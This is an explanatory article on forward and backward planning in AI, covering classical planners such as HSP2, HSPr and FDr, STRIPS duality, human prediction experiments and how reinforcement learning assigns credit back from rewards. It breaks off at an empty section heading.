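# Planning forward from the present and backward from the goal, in search, reinforcement learning and AI inference

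## What it means to plan forward or backward, and to learn by reinforcement

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out, before acting, a series of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. A planner can search forward from the present by considering what each available action leads to, or backward from the goal by considering what would have to come just before it. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards and penalties that follow its actions, also involves a forward and a backward direction. The system acts forward in time, but a reward often arrives long after the choice that earned it, so the learning rule has to assign credit back to earlier choices.

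### One route from both ends

A walker at home in a town of one-way streets wants to reach the museum, across a river. Streets lead from home to the park, the market and the station. From the park the walker can go to the lake or the zoo, from the market to the school or the bridge, and from the station to the depot or the bridge. The bridge leads to the museum. The lake, the zoo, the school and the depot are dead ends.

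Working forward, the walker lists the three places one street from home, then the five places two streets away, and finds the museum on the third round, after looking at nine places. Working backward, the walker looks at four places, because only the bridge leads to the museum, only the market and the station lead to the bridge, and home leads to both. Either way, the plan is to walk from home to the market or the station, then to the bridge, then to the museum.

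*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) defines a state as a description of the system at one point in time. It adds the common Markov assumption, that the present state holds everything from the past that matters for predicting the future. The walker's state is where the walker stands. An action is a step that changes the state, such as taking a street, and the goal is the state, or set of states, to reach. The map is a model of the environment. A forward model predicts which state follows an action, and a backward model predicts which state came before. A rollout is a sequence of steps played or imagined forward from a state, such as tracing a route on the map from home with a finger.

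In most planning problems, a state is a set of facts rather than a place. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) gives the example of a person who is locked inside a house without the keys and wants to be outside with them. Three yes-or-no facts describe the situation, so there are eight possible states. Forward search, which planning researchers also call progression, starts from the current state and considers picking up the keys, then opening the door, then leaving. Backward search, or regression, starts from the goal of being outside with the keys. Leaving could achieve this if the person were inside with the keys and the door were open. Opening the door could achieve that if the person already had the keys. Picking up the keys meets this requirement, and the remaining conditions already hold in the starting state.

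*Duality in STRIPS planning* gives the exact rule for such a backward step. STRIPS is a notation that grew out of a 1971 planner for the robot Shakey. It describes each action by its preconditions, the facts it makes true (its add list) and the facts it makes false (its delete list). For a sub-goal t and an action a, *Duality in STRIPS planning* (2013) defines the earlier sub-goal t′ as

t′ = (t \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a), on condition that del(a) ∩ t = ∅

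The new sub-goal t′ is t without the conditions the action achieves, plus the conditions the action requires. The planner rejects any action that would make part of t false. In any state that satisfies t′, the action can be taken and leads to a state that satisfies t.

The goal in the house example places no condition on the door, so two of the eight states satisfy it, one with the door locked and one with it open. A backward search therefore usually handles sets of states, while a forward search handles one state at a time.

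### What each direction costs

The branching factor is the average number of nodes that follow each node in a search. Suppose that every state offers ten actions and the goal is six steps away. Forward search then has 10⁶, or 1,000,000, sequences of actions to consider. If ten states also lead into each state, a search that starts from both ends and meets in the middle has 10³ + 10³, or about 2,000. If only three states lead into each state, backward search alone has 3⁶, or 729. A two-ended search could reduce this further by taking more steps in the direction with fewer branches. Two steps forward and four back give 10² + 3⁴, or 181.

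These figures count sequences, not distinct states, so a planner does less work than this if it recognises states it has already visited. The assumption of ten ways out and three ways in also cannot hold on average across a finite map. Every street that leaves one place enters another, so the average number of ways in equals the average number of ways out. One direction can take less work only because the two searches cover different parts of the map. The backward search was short because the walker's home has three streets out and the museum has one street in.

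Real problems have far larger branching factors than ten. Aiello and Georgievski describe a freight problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, where the action "load" has 45 million versions. Backward search has an advantage here because it considers only actions that supply part of the goal. If a person owns ten keys and needs one of them, forward search has to try picking up each key, while backward search considers only the one needed. But Aiello and Georgievski report that planners use forward search more often, because good heuristics (estimates of the remaining distance, used to guide a search) are hard to design for the sets of states that backward search works with.

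Terrain can favour either search direction. In route-finding, *Static and Dynamic Path Planning Using Incremental Heuristic Search* (2018) found that forward search spends more effort around obstacles that curve towards the start, and backward search around obstacles that curve towards the goal. It also notes that forward planning can be much more efficient in unknown terrain, because a robot has seen the ground around itself but has only optimistic guesses about the ground near the goal.

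Bidirectional search, which works from both the start and the goal, must keep a list of the states at the edge of each half and compare every new state with the other half's list. The first state where the halves meet may not be on the lowest-cost path, so the general scheme in *Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics* (2025) tracks the cost of the best complete path found so far and a lower bound on the cost of any path. The search continues until the lower bound reaches the cost of the best path found.

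It is hard to predict when adding the second search will reduce the total work. One older analysis predicted that two-ended search would do worse than one-way search wherever the one-way search does most of its work before the halfway point of the solution. *On Parallel External-Memory Bidirectional Search* (2024) tested this on two puzzles, the Towers of Hanoi and the sliding-tile 15-puzzle, with searches guided by a precomputed table of distance estimates. The one-way program did most of its work before the midpoint in 19 of 20 Hanoi problems and in all the 15-puzzles, but the two-ended program still expanded fewer states in all of these.

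### What backward search needs

Backward search needs a goal that the planner can specify in advance. A walker who wants "somewhere pleasant for lunch" has no last street to start from, but can walk forward and recognise a good place on arrival. *The GRT Planning System* (2011) observes that incomplete goals also tend to lead backward search into invalid states, which are combinations of facts that could never occur. To avoid this, the GRT planner works backward from the goal once, before the search, to estimate distances, and then uses those estimates to guide a forward search.

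A backward planner also needs a way to compute a state's predecessors. A video game turns the present screen and a button press into the next screen, but it provides no way to recover the previous one, and several pasts may lead to the same screen. Chance adds more possible predecessors. Boutilier and colleagues imagine an office robot whose moves succeed 90% of the time and otherwise leave it where it was. If that robot is now in the hallway, it may have just arrived, or it may have tried to leave and failed. A forward model is much easier to get, since anyone who can run the system or watch it run can collect examples of which states follow which.

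### Bottlenecks

The bridge in the walker's town is a bottleneck, which is a state or small set of states that every route to the goal must pass through. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning at several time scales, gives the examples of a doorway between two rooms and a key that unlocks the later levels of a video game.

A known bottleneck shrinks the search in either direction. Suppose that in the earlier problem, with ten choices at each of six steps, every solution passes through one known state after three steps. A forward planner can search for that state (1,000 sequences) and then search from it to the goal (another 1,000). The total is 2,000, the same as for the two-ended search, but the planner doesn't have to compute any predecessors. Bottlenecks also help a learner, because it has to pass credit for a reward back only along routes through the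 bottleneck.

These states are hard to find. One method in the survey, Q-Cut, represents the states as a network and looks for the weakest set of connections whose removal would separate the start from the goal. Another compares successful attempts with failed ones and picks out the states that occur mainly in the successes, so the agent must solve the problem several times before the method can help. Most such methods need an explicit map of separate states, and they scale badly to large or continuous problems.

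### From Greek geometry to the Bellman equation

Working backward is much older than computers, and Greek geometers called it analysis. Pappus of Alexandria described the method around 300 AD. The geometer assumes that the thing sought is already done, asks what it results from, then asks the same of each answer until reaching something already known. In the translation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analysis*, Pappus calls this "a solution backwards". The geometer then reversed the steps to write the proof in forward order, which was called synthesis. The longer extract in MacTutor's *Pappus on analysis and synthesis in geometry* adds that if the backward steps lead to something impossible, the original problem is impossible too. The mathematician George Pólya included an entry on "Working backwards" in *How to Solve It*, his 1945 guide to problem solving.

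Computer science took up the idea in the 1950s. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) presented a program that used means-ends analysis, which compares the present state with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks for an action that reduces it. If the action is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a new sub-goal. Means-ends analysis mixes the two directions, since the goal determines which actions to consider while the actions apply to the present state. The Turing Award citation that opens Newell and Simon (1976) lists means-ends analysis and heuristic search among their basic contributions. In logic, backward chaining also works from a goal to sub-goals. To establish that a parcel may ship, a program finds a rule with that conclusion, such as "a paid parcel with an address may ship", and then tries to establish that the parcel is paid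 for and has an address.

The mathematician Richard Bellman came to the subject by studying decisions made in stages, such as those in running a production line or managing an inventory. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, pointed out that listing every possible sequence of decisions to find the best one becomes unmanageable with even a moderate number of stages. It also produces more information than necessary, because a rule that gives the right decision in each state is enough. In reinforcement learning such a rule is called a policy, and it may be a table, a neural network or an entire search procedure.

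Bellman's principle of optimality says that whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to. From this he derived an equation that links the best result obtainable with N stages left to the best result obtainable with N − 1. His basic version scored only the final state. Reinforcement learning usually allows a reward at every step, and for actions with certain effects the Bellman equation then reads

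V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the value of state s, the total future reward the agent can expect from it. R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Under the equation, a state's value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, for the available action that makes this sum largest. When an action's effects are uncertain, the reward and the next state's value become averages over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

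Suppose that arriving at the museum gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. The bridge is then worth 1, the market and the station 0.9 each, and home 0.81. The park is worth 0, like the dead ends beyond it. It is simplest to calculate these values backward from the museum, because each depends on the values that come after it. The walker can then use them without reasoning backward. At home, the walker compares the park's 0 with the market's 0.9 and sets off for the market.

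A route-finder that searches backward from the goal also records, for each place it reaches, the length of the best known path from there to the goal. *Static and Dynamic Path Planning Using Incremental Heuristic Search* points out that a robot may be able to reuse those records when a road closes, instead of planning from scratch. In *On a routing problem* (1956), Bellman used dynamic programming to find the quickest route by road through a network of cities. His method is guaranteed to finish after a limited number of rounds of calculation.

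Bellman's method assumes a known model of the environment. A reinforcement learner often has no such model and must learn the values of states from experience. It does this with backups, which update a state's value using the values of the states that follow it. Backups are one way to address the credit assignment problem, which is to work out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later reward. Values are easiest to compute backward from the end, but the learner experiences events in forward order, a difficulty that recurs throughout the subject.

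### Four meanings of "backward"

Researchers use the word "backward" for at least four different things, and a system can do any one of them without the others.

Backward search over states moves from the museum to the bridge to the market and produces a plan. Updating values backward only means that the learner computes the bridge's value before the market's. It can do this without ever searching from the goal. For example, it may have reached the museum by luck while walking forward, then gone through its record of the walk from the last step to the first.

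For language models, "backward" can also describe the order in which a plan is written. A language model is autoregressive, which means that it writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it. In *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024), "backward planning" means giving a language model the usual start and goal and asking it to write the plan in reverse order. For a route from home to the museum, the model would write "museum, bridge, market, home", still one token at a time from "museum" to "home". The order of the words does not show whether the model's computation began from the goal.

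Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, works back from the error at the network's output through its layers to calculate how much each internal weight contributed. The training program then adjusts the weights. This is not backward planning, because the layers are stages of one calculation rather than moments in a plan. A network that learns to label photographs is trained this way too, though it does no planning. The distinction is a little less clear when a network runs over many time steps, because the gradients (the measures of each weight's contribution) also pass back through those steps. They are still used to adjust weights, not to work out what must happen before the goal.

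### Training and inference

Training changes a system's weights or its table of values, and inference runs the trained system to get an output. Planning can happen during either. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes decision-time planning, in which an agent uses its model to improve the action it is about to take, from background planning, in which the agent uses the model to improve itself while it is not interacting with the real environment. The walker who studies the map at each corner is planning at decision time. Studying it the evening before, to form good habits for the next day's walk, is background planning.

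*Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compares the two styles on tasks that call for fast responses. In their classical forms, decision-time planning did worse than background planning. In their modern forms, decision-time planning could match or beat background planning, both when the agent plans while still learning and when it has to transfer what it learned to a new task.

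Both training and inference can involve forward and backward steps, so describing training as backward and inference as forward is only partly right. During training, a learner gathers experience forward, one step after another, and backups carry value from rewards to earlier states. At inference, many trained systems choose an action by rolling possible futures forward, but programs that search a tree of moves during a game also pass values back up the tree before every move. A trained policy can also map the present state directly to an action, with no rollout.

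So it is an open question whether the formula describes how these systems work or only how people like to summarise them. Answering it for a given system means establishing what runs forward, what runs backward, and at which stage. Classical planners are the simplest place to begin because they do not learn from reward, so anything that runs backward in them does so while they are solving the problem.

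## One planner run in both directions: HSP2 and HSPr

Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, built two planners that differ in little except direction, which allows a fair comparison of forward and backward search. HSP2 searches forward from the starting state, and HSPr searches backward from the goal. Both use the same search algorithm and the same way of estimating distances. They work on problems written in STRIPS, which describes each action by its preconditions, add list and delete list.

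### Four blocks in each direction

Suppose that block a sits on block d, while b, c and d stand on a table. The goal is to have c on d and a on b. Only a block with nothing on top of it, a "clear" block, can move or receive another block. In STRIPS, the action "move a from d to b" has these parts:

- preconditions: a is on d, a is clear, b is clear
- add list: a is on b, d is clear
- delete list: a is on d, b is clear

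Forward search begins with seven possible moves, because each of the three clear blocks can go onto either of the other two and a can also go onto the table. One of these moves puts a on b, which leaves d clear. Moving c from the table to d then reaches the goal.

Backward search begins with the subgoals "c on d" and "a on b" and looks for an action that could have come last. "Move c from the table to d" adds "c on d", so the regression rule replaces that subgoal with the action's preconditions: "c on the table", "c clear" and "d clear". With "a on b", that makes four subgoals. The action before it could be "move a from d to b", which adds both "a on b" and "d clear". Its preconditions, "a on d", "a clear" and "b clear", replace those two. All five remaining subgoals hold in the starting state, so the search ends with the same two-move plan.

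As in the house example, a backward node represents a set of states. The goal doesn't specify what lies under b and d, so three arrangements satisfy it: two separate towers, or either tower stacked on the other. Bonet and Geffner point out that this makes forward and backward search different in planning, whereas they are symmetric in a sliding-tile puzzle, where the goal is one complete arrangement.

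### States that could never occur

HSPr steps back only through actions that add at least one subgoal and delete none. Six moves qualify for the goal above, since c could have come from the table, from a or from b, and a could have come from the table, from c or from d. Two of the six are impossible, but the regression rule doesn't exclude them. For example, if the last move took a from d to b, then a and c were both on d just before it, since the move didn't affect c, and a block has room for only one other block on top of it.

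Planning researchers call such a node a spurious state, meaning that no sequence of actions leads to it from the starting state. Forward search never generates one, because it reaches every state by legal moves from the starting state. A backward planner can waste a lot of effort on spurious states, because everything it generates further back from one is useless too.

HSPr catches some of them with mutexes, which are pairs of facts that it can prove will never hold together. It starts with a list of candidate pairs and removes the ones it cannot justify. A pair survives if it does not hold at the start and every action that adds one of the two facts either deletes the other or has a precondition that forms a surviving pair with the other. For example, "c on d" and "a on d" survive because putting c on d requires d to be clear, and "d clear" and "a on d" are also a surviving pair. HSPr then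 discards any node that contains a listed pair. The method does not find every mutex, and it cannot detect that three facts are impossible together if each pair of them is possible.

### Why searching backward was faster

Both planners choose which node to explore next with a heuristic that ignores delete lists, as if facts stayed true once achieved. The estimated cost of reaching a fact p from a state s is

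g(p, s) = 0 if p is true in s; otherwise the minimum, over actions a that add p, of 1 + g(pre(a), s)

The cost of a set of facts, such as an action's preconditions or the whole goal, is the sum of its members' costs. Bonet and Geffner calculate these costs with what is essentially the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm, which is related to the method in Bellman's *On a routing problem*.

In a forward search the state s is different at every node, so HSP2 has to repeat the calculation each time. These calculations took more than 80% of its running time. In a backward search, every node needs an estimate of its distance from the same starting state. HSPr therefore calculates the cost of each fact once, before the search, and then only adds up the costs of the subgoals at each node. As a result, it generated nodes six to seven times faster.

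The shortcut does not help HSPr avoid spurious states. In the four-block problem, the correct first step back leaves "a on b" and "d clear" to achieve, at an estimated cost of 1 each. The impossible step leaves only "c on d", at an estimated cost of 2. Both states therefore score 2, although the first is one move from the start and the second is unreachable. Without mutexes, HSPr's scores would not favor the correct step.

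### Results in six domains

Bonet and Geffner ran the two planners on six standard families of problems, which planning researchers call domains.

| Domain | Backward HSPr compared with forward HSP2 |
|---|---|
| Logistics (delivering packages by truck and aeroplane) | About four times faster, often with longer plans |
| Gripper (a two-handed robot carrying balls between rooms) | Faster, by a margin that grew with problem size, and with better plans |
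| Sliding-tile puzzles | Solved a 15-puzzle that HSP2 missed |
| Blocks World | No better |
| Towers of Hanoi | Solved three of six problems; HSP2 solved all six |
| Tire-World (changing a flat tyre) | Solved one of three problems; HSP2 solved all three |

Branching factors do not explain these results, although the usual argument for backward search is that it has fewer branches. In Blocks World, the average branching factor ranged across the problems from 16.83 to 84.62 for forward search and from 4.73 to 12.15 for backward search. HSPr had less than half as many branches and generated nodes several times faster, but it did no better than HSP2. In Logistics, where HSPr did better, the forward branching factor was often smaller than the backward one.

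Bonet and Geffner give two other explanations. One is spurious states, which they tested by expanding HSPr's list of candidate mutexes to all pairs of facts. HSPr then solved all three Tire-World problems, so undetected mutexes had caused at least part of its failure there. In Logistics, however, the longer list made HSPr several times slower, because it had to check every node against many useless mutexes. A complete list is impractical in general, since finding all mutex pairs is as hard as deciding whether a plan exists.

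The other explanation is that HSP2 benefits from recomputing its heuristic in every state, although this is slow. The heuristic is crude, and recomputing it can correct earlier errors. HSPr keeps its original estimates throughout the search. That does little harm in Logistics or Gripper, where delivering one item hardly affects the next, but it matters in Hanoi, where progress on one disk repeatedly undoes progress on another.

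### Turning one direction into the other

It would be natural to conclude that backward search is a different and harder kind of computation. Martin Suda's *Duality in STRIPS planning* shows that in STRIPS it is not. Suda describes a way to transform any planning task into a "dual" task, such that searching forward in the dual performs exactly the same operations as searching backward in the original. (Bart Massey had obtained a more general version of the result in 1999.)

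The transformation swaps each action's preconditions with its delete list and leaves the add list unchanged. If X is the set of all facts, I the starting state and G the goal, the dual task starts from X \ G, all facts not in the original goal. Its goal is X \ I, all facts not in the original starting state.

In the block problem, the dual starts with every fact true except "c on d" and "a on b". The dual version of "move c from the table to d" requires "c on the table" and "d clear", which the original action deletes. Both are true, so the action is available. It makes "c on d" true and makes the original preconditions, "c on the table", "c clear" and "d clear", false. The false facts are now those three and "a on b", which are the four subgoals that backward search had after its first step. A fact is false in the dual exactly when backward search in the original currently needs it, so the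 dual has a solution if and only if the original has one.

The proof assumes that every goal and precondition is a list of facts that must be true, as in STRIPS. It does not directly apply to planning languages in which an action can require a fact to be false.

Suda then tested how hard the dual tasks are by giving three well-known planners three minutes for each of 1,564 problems from the International Planning Competition. FF, a forward heuristic planner, solved 1,009 of the originals and 136 of the duals. LAMA, another forward planner and a recent competition winner, solved 1,192 originals and 175 duals. Mp, which translates planning into a logic problem, solved 1,114 originals and 329 duals.

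### Equivalent in form, unequal in practice

These results are consistent with the proof, because the duality matches backward search on one task with forward search on another. It does not imply that both directions take equal effort on the same task. In the problems that people write down, the starting state lists every fact, and those facts obey regularities that no action breaks, such as each block being in one place at a time. A forward planner therefore reaches only states that obey these regularities, and many planners also extract them beforehand to speed up the search. The goal usually lists only a few facts and leaves the regularities out.

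In the dual tasks, the regularities still exist, but they hold when tracing actions back from the goal. Ordinary planners don't check for these backward regularities because doing so rarely helps on ordinary problems. Suda added the missing checks to FF one at a time. Discarding actions that made no new fact true raised the number of dual problems FF solved from 136 to 204. Checking for the backward regularities as well raised it to 682. Finally, skipping an opening phase of the search that usually failed on these tasks brought the total to 695.

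Suda concludes that the difference between the directions comes from the benchmarks and is not inherent in the search methods. The repairs support most of this, since one missing kind of information accounts for the largest part of the gap. But the repaired planner still solved about 300 fewer problems on the duals than the unmodified FF did on the originals. In most domains its heuristic also gave much lower estimates on the dual, so the search had less guidance.

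In three domains, the dual was easier to solve than the original. In Woodworking, the repaired FF solved 44 of 50 problems through their duals, while the standard planner solved 18 of the originals. The corresponding counts were 17 and 7 of 30 in Floortile, in which robots paint the squares of a grid, and 45 and 39 of 50 in PSR.

### The revival of regression

By then most planning researchers had given up on backward search. Alcázar, Borrajo and colleagues (2013), in *Revisiting Regression in Planning*, tried to update it with ideas that others had developed for forward planners. *Generation and Exploitation of Intermediate Goals in Automated Planning* (Alcázar Saiz, 2014) gives a longer account, and attributes HSPr's decline to spurious states and the difficulty of recognising repeated work. A forward planner can look up whether it has seen a state before. A backward planner that has already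 explored the single subgoal "a on b" gains nothing from exploring "a on b and c clear" at the same or greater plan cost, but a simple lookup would miss this because it finds only exact matches.

The new planner, FDr, avoids generating many spurious states that would otherwise have to be discarded. If a backward node contains a tower of blocks and an empty robot arm, half the actions in Blocks World qualify as the last step, because they leave the arm empty. Only one of them, stacking the top block, leads to a possible state. FDr rules out the others by checking whether an action's outcome is incompatible with any subgoal, even one the action does not explicitly delete.

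FDr also filled gaps in its incomplete states by elimination. In Floortile, backward search can find a plan in which one robot paints the entire grid. That plan includes a state in which every square is painted, clear or occupied by that robot. No two of these facts contradict each other, but the second robot has to be somewhere and no square is left for it, so the planner can discard the state.

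On the problems of the 2011 competition, the best version of FDr solved 128, compared with 111 for HSPr and 191 for Fast Downward, a leading forward planner. The results varied widely between domains. FDr solved 20 Floortile problems and Fast Downward only 3, because a forward planner can easily have the robot paint itself into a corner and is slow to detect it. This agrees with what Suda found in the same domain by a different method. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, Fast Downward solved 19 problems and no version of FDr solved more than 3. In Barman, where a robot mixes drinks, Fast Downward solved 18 and the backward planners solved none, because they could not rule out impossible states, such as a shaker that is both clean and contains an ingredient.

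### What leading planners do now

The strongest recent planners mostly search forward. *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) reports that, in the latest classical contest, Scorpion Maidu and Levitron jointly won the track for plan quality and DecStar won the track for speed. Corrêa, Francès and colleagues (2023) built Scorpion Maidu on Scorpion, which extends Fast Downward. Levitron combines Maidu with another planner, and DecStar also extends Fast Downward.

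Backward search had a larger role in the track for optimal plans, as half of a two-ended search. The winner, Ragnarok, solved 77 problems by running several planners in turn. On plain STRIPS problems, it runs Scorpion, which searches forward, for 898 seconds, SymK, which searches from both ends, for 716, and two versions of DecStar for a combined 94 (Drexler, Gnad and colleagues, 2023, *Ragnarok*). A backward node stands for many states at once, but this is less of a disadvantage for SymK because it stores whole sets of states in compact diagrams. Running by itself in the competition, SymK solved 37 problems, while the version of Scorpion in Seipp (2023), *Scorpion 2023*, solved 74. Ragnarok's small lead over Scorpion suggests that the different methods succeed on partly different problems.

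In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) reran 29 planners from the competition's history on modern computers, with problems from 42 domains. Levitron solved the most problems, 953. System R, a backward planner from 2000, solved 269, while FF, from the same year, solved 537. But System R solved all 30 problems in the Scanalyzer domain, where almost no other planner solved more than 20.

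Some planners that search forward also use regression. Scorpion gets its heuristic from simplified copies of the problem, which merge many states into one. To refine a copy, it finds a plan there, tests the plan on the real problem and splits merged states where the plan fails. It used to test each plan forward from the starting state. In *When CEGAR Meets Regression*, Pozo, Torralba and Linares López (2024) tested the plans backward from the goal instead, which raised the number of problems Scorpion solved from 727 to 743 out of 1,260. With only one simplified copy, the backward tests usually gave a less accurate estimate for the starting state but better estimates across the rest of the problem, which matter more in a long search.

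*Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) uses regression to learn general rules from solved examples. In one example, a robot and a dog are in the kitchen, and the robot has to fetch a cake from the backyard. The paper's program, MOOSE, takes the shortest plan and works back through it from the goal. The last step, putting the cake down, requires only that the robot is in the kitchen and holding the cake, so MOOSE leaves out the dog's position. It then replaces the cake and the kitchen with variables to get a rule for putting down any object in any place. MOOSE applies the rules it learns forward to new problems.

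MOOSE therefore fits the formula "backward in training, forward at inference", although it learns from worked solutions rather than rewards. HSPr does not fit, because it has no training stage and solves a problem by first computing cost estimates forward from the start and then searching backward from the goal.

### Which direction people use

Most models of human decision-making assume that people predict forward, from an action to its results. Sharp and Eldar (2024), in *Humans adaptively deploy forward and backward prediction*, tested this in six preregistered experiments with 1,299 participants. People predicted backward in "divergent" environments, where possible future events outnumber present ones, and forward in "convergent" environments, where there are fewer. In both cases they used the direction that needs fewer predictions. The researchers' own account, *Why people predict backward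 or forward*, compares backward prediction to tracing a paper maze from its exit, which is easier when the maze has many dead ends and only one route out.

Participants learned over many trials how some emojis led, with various probabilities, to others. They then chose the actions most likely to lead to emojis that now carried large rewards, without being told whether they were right. To find out which direction participants were using, the experimenters varied how often each starting emoji appeared during learning.

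Suppose a clock leads to a trident 60% of the time and a leaf leads to it 80% of the time, but 75 of 100 learning trials begin with the clock and only 25 with the leaf. The participant sees 45 tridents that follow a clock and 20 that follow a leaf. Someone who predicts forward will choose the leaf, which is the better option. Someone who starts from the trident and recalls what usually came before it will choose the clock. Predicting backward in this way takes less work but is biased towards whatever was common during learning, and people's choices show this bias.

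The evidence for this simple form of backward prediction is strong. A more careful form that corrected for how often each emoji appeared would be hard to distinguish from forward prediction from choices alone. The researchers suggest that telling the two apart may require measuring brain activity. They also leave open whether people predict in both directions at once.

The pattern held when participants had to plan two actions to reach the goal. Their choice of direction followed the relative number of possibilities on each side, which is much like the branching factor. Yet the branching factor had been a poor guide to whether HSPr would beat HSP2. One likely reason for the difference is that participants learned from sequences they had seen, so every predecessor they could recall was real, whereas HSPr had to derive its predecessors from a rule that also produces impossible ones.

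## How value travels back from a reward: a four-state corridor

Like the people in Sharp and Eldar's experiments, a reinforcement learner can use only its own past steps to work out the value of each state before a reward.

An agent walks down a corridor of four states, from A through B and C to D, and leaves through an exit beyond D. Leaving gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. One walk from A to the exit is an episode. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the correct values are 1 for D, 0.9 for C, 0.81 for B and 0.729 for A, but the agent begins with an estimate of 0 for all four.

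### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning changes an estimate after every step. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

The target is r + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The difference in the brackets is the TD error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target. In the corridor α is 1, so the estimate moves all the way.

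In the first episode, the steps from A to B, B to C and C to D change no estimates, because they give no reward and lead to states with an estimate of 0. The last step sets D's estimate to 1. In the second episode, the step from C to D sets C's estimate to 0.9. B's estimate stays at 0, because the agent updated it one step earlier, when C's estimate was still 0.

| After episode | A | B | C | D |
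|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Value moves back one state per episode, so a corridor of 1,000 states would take 1,000 episodes. The delay comes from updating the states in the order the agent visits them. If the agent records its first walk and applies the same four updates in reverse, a single pass sets D to 1, C to 0.9, B to 0.81 and A to 0.729. With a learning rate of 0.5, value would still reach A in one reverse pass, but the estimates would be only 0.5 for D, 0.225 for C, 0.101 for B and 0.046 for A.

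In all of these cases, the agent walks forward from A to the exit, and only the credit moves back. The agent doesn't need a backward model because it has recorded the order of the states. Unlike HSPr's backward search, a reverse pass over a recorded walk never produces impossible states, but it covers only states the agent has visited.

### Monte Carlo returns

The TD target relies on another estimate, which may be wrong. Monte Carlo learning avoids this by waiting until the episode ends and using the rewards that actually followed. The return from step t is

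G = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

and the update moves V(s) towards G instead of r + γV(s′). In the corridor, the return from A is 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729, so all four estimates are correct after one episode.

Monte Carlo estimates have high variance when outcomes vary. Suppose the exit gives a reward of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the average is still 1. With a learning rate of 1, Monte Carlo learning sets A to either 1.458 or 0 after each episode, never to its expected value of 0.729. A smaller learning rate averages over many episodes, but on longer routes more chance events affect each return, so the learner needs more episodes.

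One-step TD learning has the opposite problem, bias. A's target depends on the estimate for B and not on anything later in the episode, so one lucky exit doesn't disturb it. But B's estimate starts at 0, so A's target does too, and it stays wrong in every episode until value arrives from the exit. However, TD learning can combine experience from different walks. If a second entrance, Z, opens into B after the agent has learned B's value of 0.81, a single step from Z to B gives Z a value of 0.729, even if the agent never finishes that walk.

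An n-step return adds up n actual rewards and then uses an estimate for the rest. With n = 2, the first episode sets the values of D and C, and the second sets the values of B and A. Value travels back n states per episode, with more variance but less bias than in one-step TD learning.

### Eligibility traces

Eligibility traces spread credit over many earlier states without waiting for the episode to end. Each state has a trace, a number that goes up by 1 when the agent visits the state and is multiplied by γλ at every later step, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. After each step, the learner adds to every state's estimate the product of α, the current TD error and that state's trace.

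With λ = 0.5, the traces shrink by a factor of 0.45 per step. When the agent first leaves the corridor, the TD error is 1, so the new estimates equal the traces: 1 for D, 0.45 for C, 0.203 for B and 0.091 for A. After the second episode, A has reached 0.365 and B 0.608, while C and D are already correct. In this corridor, λ = 0 gives one-step TD learning and λ = 1 gives the Monte Carlo result. Values in between trade bias against variance, as n does. This method, TD(λ), doesn't need a record of the walk, because the traces hold all the past information it uses.

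This works less well with neural networks. A network has no separate entry for each state, so the trace stores gradients, which give the direction to change the weights to raise each visited state's value. Gupta, Jordan and colleagues point out in *From Past to Future* that the weights keep changing during the episode, while the stored gradients still describe the old network. In their two-state example, a good outcome leads TD(λ) to change the earlier state's value in the wrong direction. Recomputing every gradient with the current weights would fix this, but the computation per step would grow with the length of the episode.

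Gupta and colleagues instead propose a "bidirectional" value, which adds the reward the agent can expect from a state onward to the reward it has collected, on average, on the way there. Each update uses the estimates for both the previous and next states. In the corridor, the backward part would be 0 everywhere, since the agent gets no reward before the exit. In some harder problems with neural networks, an agent that learned this sum estimated the ordinary forward values faster than one using TD(λ).

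### Why long chains of backups go wrong

Any of these methods can handle four states, but the problem is harder when the reward is thousands of steps away and a neural network estimates the values. Suppose each estimate is 0.001 above its target. The error at D passes into C's target, C's estimate adds another 0.001, and so on. Without discounting, the estimate for the first state in a corridor of 1,000 would be 1 too high, an error as large as the reward.

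Discounting limits the total error but also shrinks the true values. At γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.05 from 3,000 steps away, while the errors in this example would add up to about 0.95. Moving one step closer raises the true value by only 0.00005, so a tiny difference in error between two actions can reverse the choice between them. An error that is the same for every action doesn't affect the choice.

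Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether such errors build up in practice. Their "combination lock" is a corridor of 256 to 4,096 states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward, the wrong one returns it to the start, and every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the goal. They trained DQN, a standard method that learns action values with a neural network, with either one-step or 64-step targets. The 64-step targets cut the number of chained backups by a factor of 64.

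As the lock grew longer, the one-step version's success rate fell faster than the other's. The two versions had similar TD errors, so their estimates matched their own targets about equally well. But the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values, and the gap widened with distance from the goal, because small errors at each step had added up along the chain. A larger network or a lower learning rate helped little or not at all.

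### Robots and a billion recorded steps

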